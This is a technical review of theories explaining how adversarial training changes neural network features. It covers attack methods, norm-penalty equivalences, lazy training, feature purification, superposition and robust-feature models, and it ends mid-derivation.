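# Feature-learning theories of how adversarial training changes a network's representations

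## Background on adversarial training, penalties and learned features

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, on inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to make the model's predictions worse. Researchers developed it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that the model misclassifies but a person would still classify correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the simple case of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction made the classifier's predictions worse, the error rate rose to 99%.

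In the same work, a small neural network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training on such altered images. The adversarially trained network's weights also looked more localized and easier to interpret. Feature-learning theories of adversarial training try to explain this difference in the weights. They concern how adversarial training changes the patterns that units inside a network respond to, and whether that change accounts for the robustness. A simpler possible explanation is that adversarial training is an indirect way of keeping some norm small, and that a simple penalty would work as well.

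### The objective and the attacks

Standard training, meaning training on unperturbed data, looks for parameters θ that make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average over inputs x and labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximization inside that average:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ τ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The vector δ is the perturbation, and the radius τ is the largest size allowed for it in a chosen norm. A bound in the ℓ∞ norm limits the change to any single pixel, while a bound in the ℓ₂ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Because the maximum is inside the average, each input gets its own worst-case perturbation. In practice, an attack algorithm searches for δ, and the training step then uses x + δ as an ordinary example with the original label y.

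The matching measure of success is robust error. For a classifier that predicts the sign of f(x), with labels +1 and −1, it is

Pr [ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ τ makes sign f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

Experiments rarely measure this quantity directly. They measure the error under a particular attack, which cannot be higher. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, distinguish the two and call the second empirical robust error. A network can look robust by this measure merely because the attack was weak.

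The fast gradient method (FGM) is the cheapest common attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, pretends that the loss is linear around x, and takes one step of full radius:

δ = τ · sign(∇ₓL) for the ℓ∞ norm, and δ = τ · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂ for the ℓ₂ norm

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the ℓ∞ version as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

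xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The projection Π moves the point back into the allowed ball around the original input whenever a step leaves it. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because a network's loss is not concave in δ. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based search gets near the worst case on such networks, though it doesn't rule out an isolated, much worse point that gradients never lead to.

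### The linear case, worked exactly

For a linear classifier, the inner maximization has an exact solution, and the penalty view of adversarial training starts from that solution.

Let f(x) = w·x, and let the loss be ℓ(y w·x), where ℓ is convex and never increases; the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the usual choice. The quantity y w·x is the margin, positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation changes the margin by y w·δ, so the attack has to make that term as negative as it can. The dual norm of w measures how far it can go:

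‖w‖∗ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of w·δ

With radius τ the lowest possible value of y w·δ is therefore −τ‖w‖∗. (The ball of allowed perturbations is symmetric, so the sign of y makes no difference.) Since ℓ never increases, the smallest margin gives the largest loss, and

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ τ of ℓ(y w·(x + δ)) = ℓ(y w·x − τ‖w‖∗)

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove a general form that also covers regression. The ℓ₂ norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ₁, the sum of absolute values.

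The second term does not depend on the input x, so the attack subtracts the same amount from every example's margin, and adversarial training acts on the model through a single number, a norm of w. Which norm it is makes a big difference. For example, a weight vector with a weight of 1 on one input and another with a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 inputs both have Euclidean length 1, so an ℓ₂ attack of radius 0.05 reduces the margin by 0.05 for each. Their ℓ₁ norms are 1 and 10, so an ℓ∞ attack of the same radius reduces the margin by 0.05 for the concentrated vector and 0.5 for the spread-out one.

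All this looks a lot like a weight-norm penalty, a term added to the loss that grows with the size of the weights:

average loss + λ‖w‖₂² or average loss + λ‖w‖₁

A penalty on the squared ℓ₂ norm of the weights is called weight decay, or ridge regression when the model is a linear regression. The Lasso uses the ℓ₁ norm instead. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Adversarial training puts its norm inside the loss, though, while these penalties are added outside it. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in logistic regression, once the model classifies an example with a comfortable margin, the loss is nearly flat and the term τ‖w‖∗ adds almost nothing to it. A penalty outside the loss does not shrink as the margin grows. They found this to be a practical problem with a network of the kind described above. Adversarial training at radius 0.25 gave good results, but an ℓ₁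 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 was already too strong, and training got stuck at over 5% error on the training set.

Adversarial training is closer to a norm penalty in linear regression, where treating the two as equivalent is a good approximation but not exact. The worst-case squared loss is (|y − w·x| + τ‖w‖∗)². On a medical dataset with ten variables, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training and the Lasso gave almost the same coefficients across the range from weak to strong regularization. They also proved that the solutions coincide under certain conditions on the data and the size of the weights. Adversarial training and norm penalties differ when the model has more parameters than examples. Adversarial training then finds the solution of smallest dual norm that fits the training data exactly, at every radius up to a threshold, whereas ridge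 regression reaches its smallest-norm solution only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

### The first-order expansion for a network

A network's output is not linear in its input, but over a small enough neighbourhood it is close. Expanding the loss gives L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL(x)·δ, and maximizing the second term over the ball is the same dual-norm problem as before, with the input gradient in place of w:

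max over ‖δ‖ ≤ τ of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + τ‖∇ₓL(x)‖∗

This suggests training on unperturbed data and adding an input-gradient penalty, λ‖∇ₓL(x)‖∗, to the loss. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to double backpropagation, a 1991 method that predates the work on adversarial examples. It also shows that training on an equal mix of original and perturbed inputs is equivalent, to first order, to adding such a penalty with weight τ/2.

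For the linear classifier, one can compare the expansion with the exact worst-case loss. If m is the margin, the input gradient of the loss is ℓ′(m) y w, so the penalty is τ|ℓ′(m)|‖w‖∗. Like the exact worst-case loss, and unlike weight decay, this penalty shrinks on confidently classified examples. Because ℓ is convex, the expansion underestimates the worst-case loss, and the error grows with the radius.

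The shortfall can be much larger in networks. The next term in the expansion is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in x, and it grows with the square of the perturbation's size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that such terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size, although the first-order term dominated in their own experiments. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, show a case where the first-order approximation fails. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, against FGSM at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Input gradients at neighbouring points no longer pointed in similar directions, so one step along the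 gradient no longer came close to the worst perturbation.

How much robustness can a gradient penalty deliver, then? Quite a lot, on one recent result. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the loss

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (τ/σ) ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

where σ is a constant from the rescaling of pixel values. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, accuracy under a strong battery of attacks was 51.6%, against 56.1% for adversarial training, at about 60% of the computing cost. At 2/255 the gap was 1.2 percentage points and at 1/255 it was 0.4. That is the pattern one would expect from a first-order approximation, though the comparison network had trained at 4/255 throughout and might have done better at the smaller radii had it trained for them. The penalty also needs smooth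 activation functions. On a network with ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, the same recipe hurt ordinary accuracy badly and barely improved robustness.

Similar accuracy under attack doesn't settle whether two networks have learned similar things. For that one has to look at the hidden units.

### Hidden features, and training that barely moves them

Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer, usually described as a two-layer network:

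f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x − bᵢ), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

Unit i outputs zero until wᵢ·x exceeds the threshold bᵢ, and then its output grows in proportion to the excess. In such a network, a "feature" is the direction wᵢ that a unit responds to. Allen-Zhu and Li use a version with mirrored pairs of units and every output weight aᵢ fixed at 1, so all the learning happens in the wᵢ.

"Feature" can also mean a property of the data. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if its sign predicts the label better than always guessing the most common label, and robust if it keeps some of that accuracy under the worst perturbation within the radius. A feature can be useful without being robust at all. In the simpler data models, a feature in this sense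 is a direction that carries information about the label.

Away from the thresholds, the input gradient of the two-layer network is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are switched on at x. It can shrink because the wᵢ get shorter, fewer units switch on, the units' contributions cancel, or the wᵢ turn towards other directions. A penalty on the gradient's norm rewards all of these alike, so we can infer little about which of them happened from a drop in the norm.

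It is also possible for a network to fit its data while the wᵢ hardly move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, describe this in terms of a linearization in the weights. Write W for all the weights, W₀ for their random starting values, and ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Then

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + ∇f(x; W₀)·(W − W₀)

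Any network follows this approximation for the first few steps of training, and in lazy training it does so until the end. When only the hidden weights of the two-layer network train, the second term is the sum of aᵢ x·(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰) over the units that were on at x before training, where wᵢ⁰ is the starting value of wᵢ. The random initialization determines which units are on for which inputs, and training does not change this. A lazy model therefore only reweights fixed features, but it can still fit the data because a very large number of tiny weight changes add up. The model is linear in its weights but not in x, so the exact formula for linear classifiers does not apply to it.

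The neural tangent kernel (NTK) expresses the same thing as a measure of similarity between inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; W)·∇f(x′; W)

For the two-layer network with trainable hidden weights, the kernel is x·x′ times the sum of aᵢ² over units that are on for both inputs. As a network's width goes to infinity, with suitable initialization and a small learning rate, the kernel stays constant throughout training, and training becomes regression with that kernel. In feature learning, the hidden weights and the kernel instead change substantially.

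Laziness can come from the scale of a network's output as well as from its width. Chizat and colleagues show that in almost any model, if the output is multiplied by a large factor α and starts at zero, the weights move by an amount of order 1/α over a fixed training time. In one experiment, they trained a student network on labels from a three-unit network. With small initial weights, the student recovered the directions of the three units. With large initial weights, it fitted the training data about as well without finding them, and in a higher-dimensional version of the task, predictions on new data got worse as the initial weights grew. Convolutional image networks also lost accuracy when trained in the lazy regime. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, likewise hold that practical networks often operate far from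 the lazy limit.

Allen-Zhu and Li point out that earlier theory mostly dealt with linear models or fixed features, where adversarial training can change only how the model combines the features. They claim that it changes the features themselves by removing dense mixtures, which are small components spread over nearly all the directions in the data. Other theories describe a different change, and a related group of theorems shows that some lazy networks cannot be robust however one trains them. The question for all of them is whether, and how, adversarial training changes the weight vectors wᵢ. If it does, it is far from clear that a penalty could cause the same change, since a weight vector can shrink without changing direction.

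## Measurements of purification in deep networks

Allen-Zhu and Li call the removal of dense mixtures by adversarial training feature purification, and they proved that it happens (their Theorem 5.3) in two-layer networks trained on synthetic data. Between 2020 and 2022 they also looked for it in deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10. The synthetic data follow a sparse coding model, in which each input combines a few elements of a large dictionary M₁, …, M_d with some noise. After standard training, the weights of a typical hidden unit have roughly the form

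w = Θ(1) · Mⱼ + Σ over j′ ≠ j of Θ(k/d) · Mⱼ′

where k is the typical number of dictionary elements in an input and Θ means "of the order of". The first term is the feature that the unit has learned, and the sum is the dense mixture.

In the theory, adversarial training removes most of the sum and keeps the first term. Allen-Zhu and Li make a correspondingly strong claim about deep networks: adversarial training mostly cleans up a small part of each feature that standard training has already found, and does little to learn new features or remove old ones.

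Purification is hard to test on photographs. Nobody knows what dictionary of features makes up photographs, or whether one exists, so nobody can split an image network's weights into a feature and a mixture. The evidence is therefore indirect and has other possible explanations. Adversarial training might instead replace the old features with new ones, delete the fragile ones entirely, or simply shrink the weights.

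### Adversarial training from standard-trained weights

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, and measured its accuracy under an ℓ₂ attack that they label ℓ₂(1, 0.25). This accuracy was 0% after standard training, 42.3% after adversarial training from random weights, and 42.2% after adversarial training from the standard-trained weights.

So a network can still become robust after standard training. If robust networks needed features that standard training never finds, and if having the wrong features made them harder to learn, the second route should have done worse. But equal accuracy doesn't show whether the two networks learned similar features, or how much the second network kept of what it started with.

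Pictures of the features are even weaker evidence. In the first layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the filters look cleaner after adversarial training, much as Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in their small digit classifier in 2014. Removing a dense mixture can make a filter look cleaner, but so can suppressing fine-grained patterns in general or replacing the filter with a smoother one. The picture of a unit in a deeper layer also depends on every layer below it, so its clarity may have little to do with the unit's own weights.

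### Comparing the same unit before and after

A more direct test is to follow individual units. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the correlation between two weight vectors as

θ(w, w′) = |w·w′| / (‖w‖₂ ‖w′‖₂)

Let θ(a, b) be the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between weight vectors a and b. Let w⁰ be a unit's starting weights, w its weights after standard training, and w′ its weights after adversarial training that starts from w. If purification occurs, θ(w⁰, w) and θ(w⁰, w′) should be small for most units, because training has found a real feature, while θ(w, w′) should be large, because adversarial training has kept that feature. For two different units, θ between one's w and the other's w′ should be small. The paper gives 0.2 and 0.8 as examples of small and large values, and its plots for CIFAR-10 networks fit this pattern.

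In deeper layers the comparison needs more care. A unit in the tenth layer takes its input from the ninth, and if adversarial training has changed the ninth layer, the same weights in the tenth now respond to something else. To get around this, Allen-Zhu and Li worked through the network one layer at a time:

1. They took the layers below the one under study from an adversarially trained network and froze them.
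2. They retrained the remaining layers with standard training and recorded the weights w.
3. They continued with adversarial training of those layers and recorded w′.

The unit then sees the same inputs at both measurements, so any difference between w and w′ reflects a change in the unit itself.

The results are evidence against wholesale replacement of features, at least when adversarial training starts from standard-trained weights. If the features had been replaced, θ(w, w′) would be about as low as the correlation between unrelated units. The low correlation with w⁰ also rules out lazy networks, whose weights would stay close to their initial directions. The high correlation for the same unit can't be explained just by all the weight vectors pointing in similar directions, because different units have low correlations with one another.

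A high correlation can still reflect a large change in a unit's weights. If w′ is w with a component perpendicular to w′ removed, a correlation of 0.8 means that the removed component had 60% of w's length. In the synthetic model, the mixture has length of order (k/d)·√d = k/√d, which is close to zero for the values of k that the theory allows, so the correlation should be close to 1. A unit with a correlation of 0.8 has kept most of its direction but has changed far more than the theorem requires.

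The correlation also does not show what changed, since adversarial training could have added a small new component to each unit instead of removing one. Some of the similarity may also come from starting at w, because a network may settle on a solution near its starting point whatever the new objective is. Measuring how much of the similarity is specific to adversarial training would require the same correlations for networks retrained for as long on some other objective.

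θ doesn't depend on the length of a unit's weight vector, so a unit whose weights all shrink by half has a correlation of exactly 1. Uniform shrinkage can't explain the gain in robustness. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies all the output scores by that constant, so the highest score stays highest and every successful attack still succeeds. To explain the gain, shrinkage would have to affect some units much more than others, and a correlation computed separately for each unit wouldn't detect that.

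In the layer-by-layer protocol, robust accuracy was still 0% when the lower layers were taken from a robust network and frozen, and the rest had only standard training. Adversarial training therefore doesn't make a network robust just by cleaning up a few filters in the lower layers. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the 0% accuracy to new mixtures that standard training builds up in the upper layers. The frozen layers may also have let some fragile information through, which the upper layers learned to use because they weren't trained against attacks.

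### Sparse reconstruction of images and perturbations

The sparse coding model also predicts that an image combines a few dictionary elements, while the perturbation that fools a standard-trained network combines very many. This is because the best attack on a dense mixture of elements points in the direction of that mixture.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with learned features as a stand-in for the unknown dictionary. Given a matrix W with one feature per column, the Lasso looks for coefficients z that make

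‖x − Wz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

small. The first term measures how badly the combination Wz reproduces x, and the ℓ₁ penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. They ran the reconstruction on images and then on adversarial perturbations, and found the contrast that the model predicts: a few features suffice for an image, whereas a perturbation is a dense combination.

This is good evidence that the attack does not simply add a faint version of one or two features from another class. It is weaker evidence that individual units mix features. Random noise would also be hard to build from a few image features, so density means little without a comparison to random noise of the same size. A perturbation can also be dense when no unit has a dense mixture in its weights, because the input gradient of a two-layer network adds up the weights of all the active units. If 500 active units each respond to a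 single pure feature, the gradient still combines 500 features.

### Low-rank updates

In a June 2022 revision, Allen-Zhu and Li added experiments that restrict adversarial training to low-rank updates. Such an update keeps a layer's weight matrix W fixed and adds to it a product UVᵀ of two thin matrices. If W is 512 × 512, an unrestricted update can adjust 262,144 numbers, while a rank-4 update can adjust only 4,096.

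Purification gives a reason to expect a low-rank update to work. Suppose the rows of W are the units' weight vectors, and each unit i contains an amount cᵢ of the same dense mixture v. Removing the mixture from every unit changes W to W − cvᵀ, which is a rank-1 update however many units there are. If there are only a few different mixtures across the units, the update still has low rank.

The result makes it hard to argue that adversarial training has to rebuild a layer. It is also further evidence against uniform shrinkage, since multiplying W by 0.9 changes it by −0.1W, which has the same rank as W. But deleting a fragile feature is also a low-rank operation. If u is a unit-length direction in the input that carries fragile information, making every unit ignore it changes W to W − (Wu)uᵀ, an update of rank 1. The update's rank alone therefore can't distinguish purification from deletion.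 That would require checking whether the update's direction carries information about the label that standard training was using.

### Superposition and the same arithmetic

More recent studies use ideas from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. A layer can represent more features than it has units if only a few features are active at once. The features' directions then have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) connected superposition to adversarial examples. In the paper's small networks, vulnerability to these examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

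The mechanism resembles that of dense mixtures. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ, then reading off feature j gives a false signal of aᵢ(fᵢ·fⱼ), where fᵢ and fⱼ are the two directions. A network can suppress small false signals with a negative bias. An attacker can get past the bias by raising many overlapping features slightly at the same time. With m features that each overlap the target by ε, and an ℓ₂ budget of τ spread evenly over them, the attacker raises each by τ/√m and adds

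m · (τ/√m) · ε = τε√m

to the target. For ε = k/d and m = d this comes to τk/√d, the same order of magnitude as the effect of a perturbation of length τ on a dense mixture. In both theories, many harmless overlaps add up to a harmful one.

The theories differ on why the overlaps exist. In the purification model, the dictionary elements are perpendicular and the network has room to respond to each one separately. The mixtures are a by-product of training and can be removed without loss. Under superposition, the network has too little room to represent everything it has learned without overlap, so reducing the overlap means representing fewer features or arranging them differently.

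*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes a synthetic classifier whose bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were features. The network learned perpendicular directions, and none of the 1,000 attacks attempted at each of several radii succeeded. With the bottleneck size fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of features rose. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

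These experiments support the mechanism that the two theories share, since attacks follow the overlaps and fail without them. They do not support purification theory's claim that standard training creates unnecessary overlaps. The theory predicts that networks will be vulnerable even when they have room for every feature, but the uncompressed classifier was not vulnerable. This doesn't refute the theory, because the data and task differ from those in the theorem, but it suggests that harmful mixtures depend on details of the training problem and that standard training doesn't always produce them.

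### Adversarial training and superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested what adversarial training does to the overlaps in small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, which controls how much superposition forms, and then trained new ones on an equal mix of original and perturbed inputs. The attack was one gradient step with an ℓ₂ radius of 10% of the input's length.

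They measured superposition as features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖²_F, divided by the number of hidden dimensions. A learned feature has a weight vector of length about 1 and an ignored one has length near 0, so the sum is roughly the number of learned features. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension and made the networks more robust. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the standard-trained network as in the robust one.

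The evidence that this is purification is mixed. Fewer features per dimension suggests that the network no longer represents some features, which should not happen if adversarial training only removes mixtures. But Gorton and Lewis found that in networks trained at the same sparsity, the overlaps between features formed very similar patterns before and after adversarial training. Many robust networks were also more robust than their level of superposition would predict, which suggests that adversarial training changed how features overlap as well as how many there were.

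The numerator of features per dimension is exactly the quantity that weight decay penalizes, so the measure can fall without any feature disappearing or changing direction. If every weight shrank by 10%, features per dimension and every overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ would fall by 19%. The reconstruction task limits such shrinkage, because the network has to return its inputs at their original size, but doesn't rule it out. Measuring the angles between features would distinguish changes in direction from changes in length.

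Vulnerability dropped sharply when the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs (two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension), even though the overlap within a pair is as large as it can be. Each feature overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can't add up many small contributions. Activating one feature also pushes its partner's output below zero, where the ReLU removes it. Neither the number of features per dimension nor a simple average of the overlaps captures this effect.

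Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in real image networks or measure it directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce another network's activations using only a few features at a time from a large learned set. They applied these to ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet at ℓ₂ radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5, with a limit of 8, 16 or 32 active features. At each limit, the autoencoders reproduced the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

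A robust network may discard fine texture, which could lower this error without reducing superposition, though Gorton and Lewis write that they can't think of a change that would do so. Without fine texture, the network's activations would vary in fewer ways and be easier to reproduce, whether or not the remaining features overlap less. Even if superposition did fall, the test couldn't show how, because cleaner versions of the same features and a smaller set of features would both help the autoencoder.

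### Whether features disappear

Counting the features bears more directly on the disagreement, because purification predicts that their number stays about the same. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates this number with sparse autoencoders as adversarial training gets stronger. Adversarial training was more likely to reduce the number on harder tasks and to increase it in larger networks. On tasks with three classes, the number rose at a perturbation radius of 0.1 and then fell at 0.3.

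That is a problem for any theory in which adversarial training always changes features in the same way. It counts against the strict version of purification, in which few features appear or disappear, and equally against a general rule that adversarial training reduces superposition. However, the number of features an autoencoder finds can differ from the number of dictionary elements. If some of the autoencoder's features describe interference, removing the interference would lower the count even with all the original features intact. An increase is harder to reconcile with purification, unless features that mixtures used to obscure have become easier to detect.

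Elimadi (2026) argues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training reduces superposition by dropping features that attacks can easily manipulate, which leaves fewer features to represent. The dropped features had more interference on average than those that remained, and the remaining features tended to form antipodal pairs.

This contradicts purification more directly than any of the other measurements. In both accounts adversarial training targets interference, but in Elimadi's it removes features that have too much interference, while in Allen-Zhu and Li's it keeps the features and removes only the interference. Both could be right about different networks. A network with little spare capacity may have to drop features to reduce their overlap, whereas one with more capacity can remove the interference and keep the features. The finding that larger networks shift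 towards more features fits this reading. Settling the question would require tracking individual features through adversarial training while varying the network's capacity, which nobody seems to have done.

Purification could also explain why networks never learn some features. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) assumes the dense mixtures described by Allen-Zhu and Li and uses them to explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. In its example, each class has two features, with 60% of the images containing both, 20% only the first and 20% only the second. A network that has learned only the first feature misclassifies the images that contain only the second, so under standard training, learning the second feature as well always helps.

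Learning the second feature initially makes the network more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training hasn't yet purified the new feature, so an attacker can exploit its mixture on every image that contains it, including the 60% that the network could already classify. In Zhou and Pei's numerical example, the response to a feature is 1, the combined weight of the mixture is 3, and the attacker can exploit 30% of the first feature's mixture and 80% of the second's. With these values, learning the second feature raises their measure of robust training error by about 0.15, so adversarial training doesn't favor learning it. If the attacker could exploit only 30% of the second mixture too, the same formula would give a fall of about 0.12, so the obstacle comes entirely from the mixture that training hasn't yet removed.

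The argument shows how purification could have side effects, but it isn't evidence that purification happens. Zhou and Pei chose the values for illustration, and a mixture three times as strong as the feature is large. They also describe k as the number of image classes, but in the original model it is the number of active dictionary elements, so a dataset's labels don't determine the size of the mixture. They report that guidance from a standard-trained network improves both ordinary and robust accuracy. This fits their account, but better labels could help adversarial training for many reasons unrelated to mixtures.

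Their account also suggests that adversarial training should work better when it starts from a standard-trained network, which already has both features. Starting this way did not improve the robust accuracy of Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34. This result covers only one network and one attack, and the network's initial features also contained mixtures, so adversarial training may have dropped some of those features before it could purify them.

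## Accounts in which robust features are strengthened or separated

In purification theory, a network's fragility comes from its weights. The features in the data are robust and standard training finds them, so adversarial training only has to clean up the network's learned versions of them. Other theorems describe data for which this is not true. In one model, standard training relies on fragile features, and a robust network has to learn the robust ones that standard training largely ignores. In another, standard training merges many robust features into one fragile direction, and a robust network has to separate them.

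### Strong, rare features and weak, common ones

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, model an image as a set of patches, each of which is a vector. Every class y has a robust feature u_y and a non-robust feature v_y, and all these features are perpendicular unit vectors. Each patch contains one of its class's two features plus Gaussian noise ξ:

x_p = α_p u_y + ξ_p (robust patch) or x_p = β_p v_y + ξ_p (non-robust patch)

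The robust feature is much stronger than the non-robust one where it appears (α is much larger than β), but it appears in far fewer patches. In a photograph of a cat, the ears fill a few patches, while a faint fur texture might run through most of the others. Each feature lies along a coordinate axis, so an ℓ∞ attack of radius τ can change the amount of any feature in any patch by up to τ. Li and Li choose a radius about as large as β. An attack of this size can erase the non-robust feature but only slightly weaken the robust one.

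The network is a small convolutional one. For each class i it has a set of filters w, and the class's score is the sum of σ(w·x_p) over filters and patches. The activation σ is a smoothed ReLU:

σ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0, z³/(3ϱ²) for 0 ≤ z ≤ ϱ, and z − 2ϱ/3 for z ≥ ϱ

This network can reach a training loss close to zero in two ways. The network is robust if every filter is a large multiple of its class's u, but an attack succeeds on almost every image if every filter is a large multiple of v. The solution it reaches therefore depends on how training proceeds.

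During training, a filter for class i has roughly the form A u_i + B v_i, with A and B both small at first. A robust patch of strength α gives the filter an input of αA, which falls in the cubic part of the activation. The slope there is (αA)²/ϱ², and the chain rule contributes another factor of α. Summing over patches gives

growth of A ∝ A² · Σ α_p³ and growth of B ∝ B² · Σ β_p³

Suppose an image has one robust patch of strength 3 and a hundred non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are 27 and 100, so the non-robust feature grows faster. The lead also compounds, because each growth rate depends on the square of the coefficient. If A and B both start at a, and we measure time in suitable units, the solutions are

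A(t) = a / (1 − 27at) and B(t) = a / (1 − 100at)

As t approaches 1/(100a), B grows without limit, while A has grown by only 37%. In the actual network, B soon leaves the cubic part of the activation and grows more slowly. But by then the network classifies the training images with confidence and the loss is nearly flat, so A receives almost no gradient and barely grows.

The outcome depends on the activation's power. With a fifth power instead of a cube, the robust sum would be 3⁵ = 243 and the non-robust sum 100, so the outcome would reverse. Li and Li exclude such cases by assuming that the non-robust sum is larger at some power of at least 3 and that the activation's power lies between 3 and that value.

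Under adversarial training, the attack takes one gradient step that lowers the score of the correct class, capped at the radius. At first the coefficients are so small that the gradient and the attack are negligible, so B grows about as it does in standard training. Once B is large enough, the attack reaches full strength. In the example, an attack of radius 1 subtracts 1 from the strength of every patch, which leaves (3 − 1)³ = 8 for the robust feature and 100 · (1 − 1)³ = 0 for the non-robust one. B stops growing, while A continues to grow until it is much larger than B. Nothing in this calculation makes B shrink, so "suppression" here means that the network stops learning the non-robust feature but does not unlearn it.

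Li and Li prove two main theorems, both for training that starts from random weights and both with high probability:

- After standard training (Theorem 4.3), the network classifies nearly all new images correctly, including images from which the robust features are missing. It fails on nearly all images when a perturbation replaces the non-robust feature of the correct class with that of another class.
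- After adversarial training (Theorem 4.4), the network classifies nearly all images from which the non-robust features are missing, and its robust error on new images is close to zero.

The perturbation in Theorem 4.3 does not depend on the trained network, which could help explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Theorem 4.4 is surprisingly strong because it holds for every perturbation within the radius, even though training uses a one-step attack. This is probably due in large part to the simple data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 network was also trained on one-step attacks, but its accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

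### Tests on synthetic and real images

In a simulation, Li and Li gave each image one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1, so the sum of cubed strengths was 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. The non-robust feature dominated throughout standard training. Under adversarial training at radius 1.2, the network learned mainly the non-robust feature for about 150 passes through the data, with perfect ordinary accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Then that feature's growth slowed, and the robust feature and robust accuracy began to rise.

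For real images the two kinds of feature are unknown, so Li and Li built datasets to stand in for them. For each image, they searched for a second image that produced nearly the same internal representation in a trained network. Images made with a standard-trained network formed a "non-robust" dataset, and images made with an adversarially trained one formed a "robust" dataset. They then trained new networks and tracked their accuracy on both datasets, using MNIST (handwritten digits) at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) at 8/255. In all three cases, standard training mainly improved accuracy on the non-robust dataset, while adversarial training limited that accuracy and raised accuracy on the robust dataset.

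These results fit the theory, but purification could also produce them. The non-robust dataset contains whatever patterns a standard-trained network responds to, including any dense mixtures in its weights. A network without those mixtures might do worse on such images even if it had kept every feature. The networks also started from random weights, so they had to learn their features during training under either theory.

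### Why gradient descent averages robust features

A network can also be fragile even when every feature in the data is robust. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, study data that form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μ_k have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the training labels give only the class, not the cluster.

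Frei and colleagues construct a robust classifier (Theorem 4.1), which is possible because the cluster centres are far apart. It has one unit per cluster, with weights 4μⱼ/d and a bias of −2. A point at the centre of cluster j gives unit j an input of 4 − 2 = 2 and every other unit an input of about −2, so only unit j is on. A perturbation must be longer than √d/8 to change the prediction.

Gradient descent does not find this network. The proof uses an earlier theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the parameter vector θ converges to that of a stationary point of the problem

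minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

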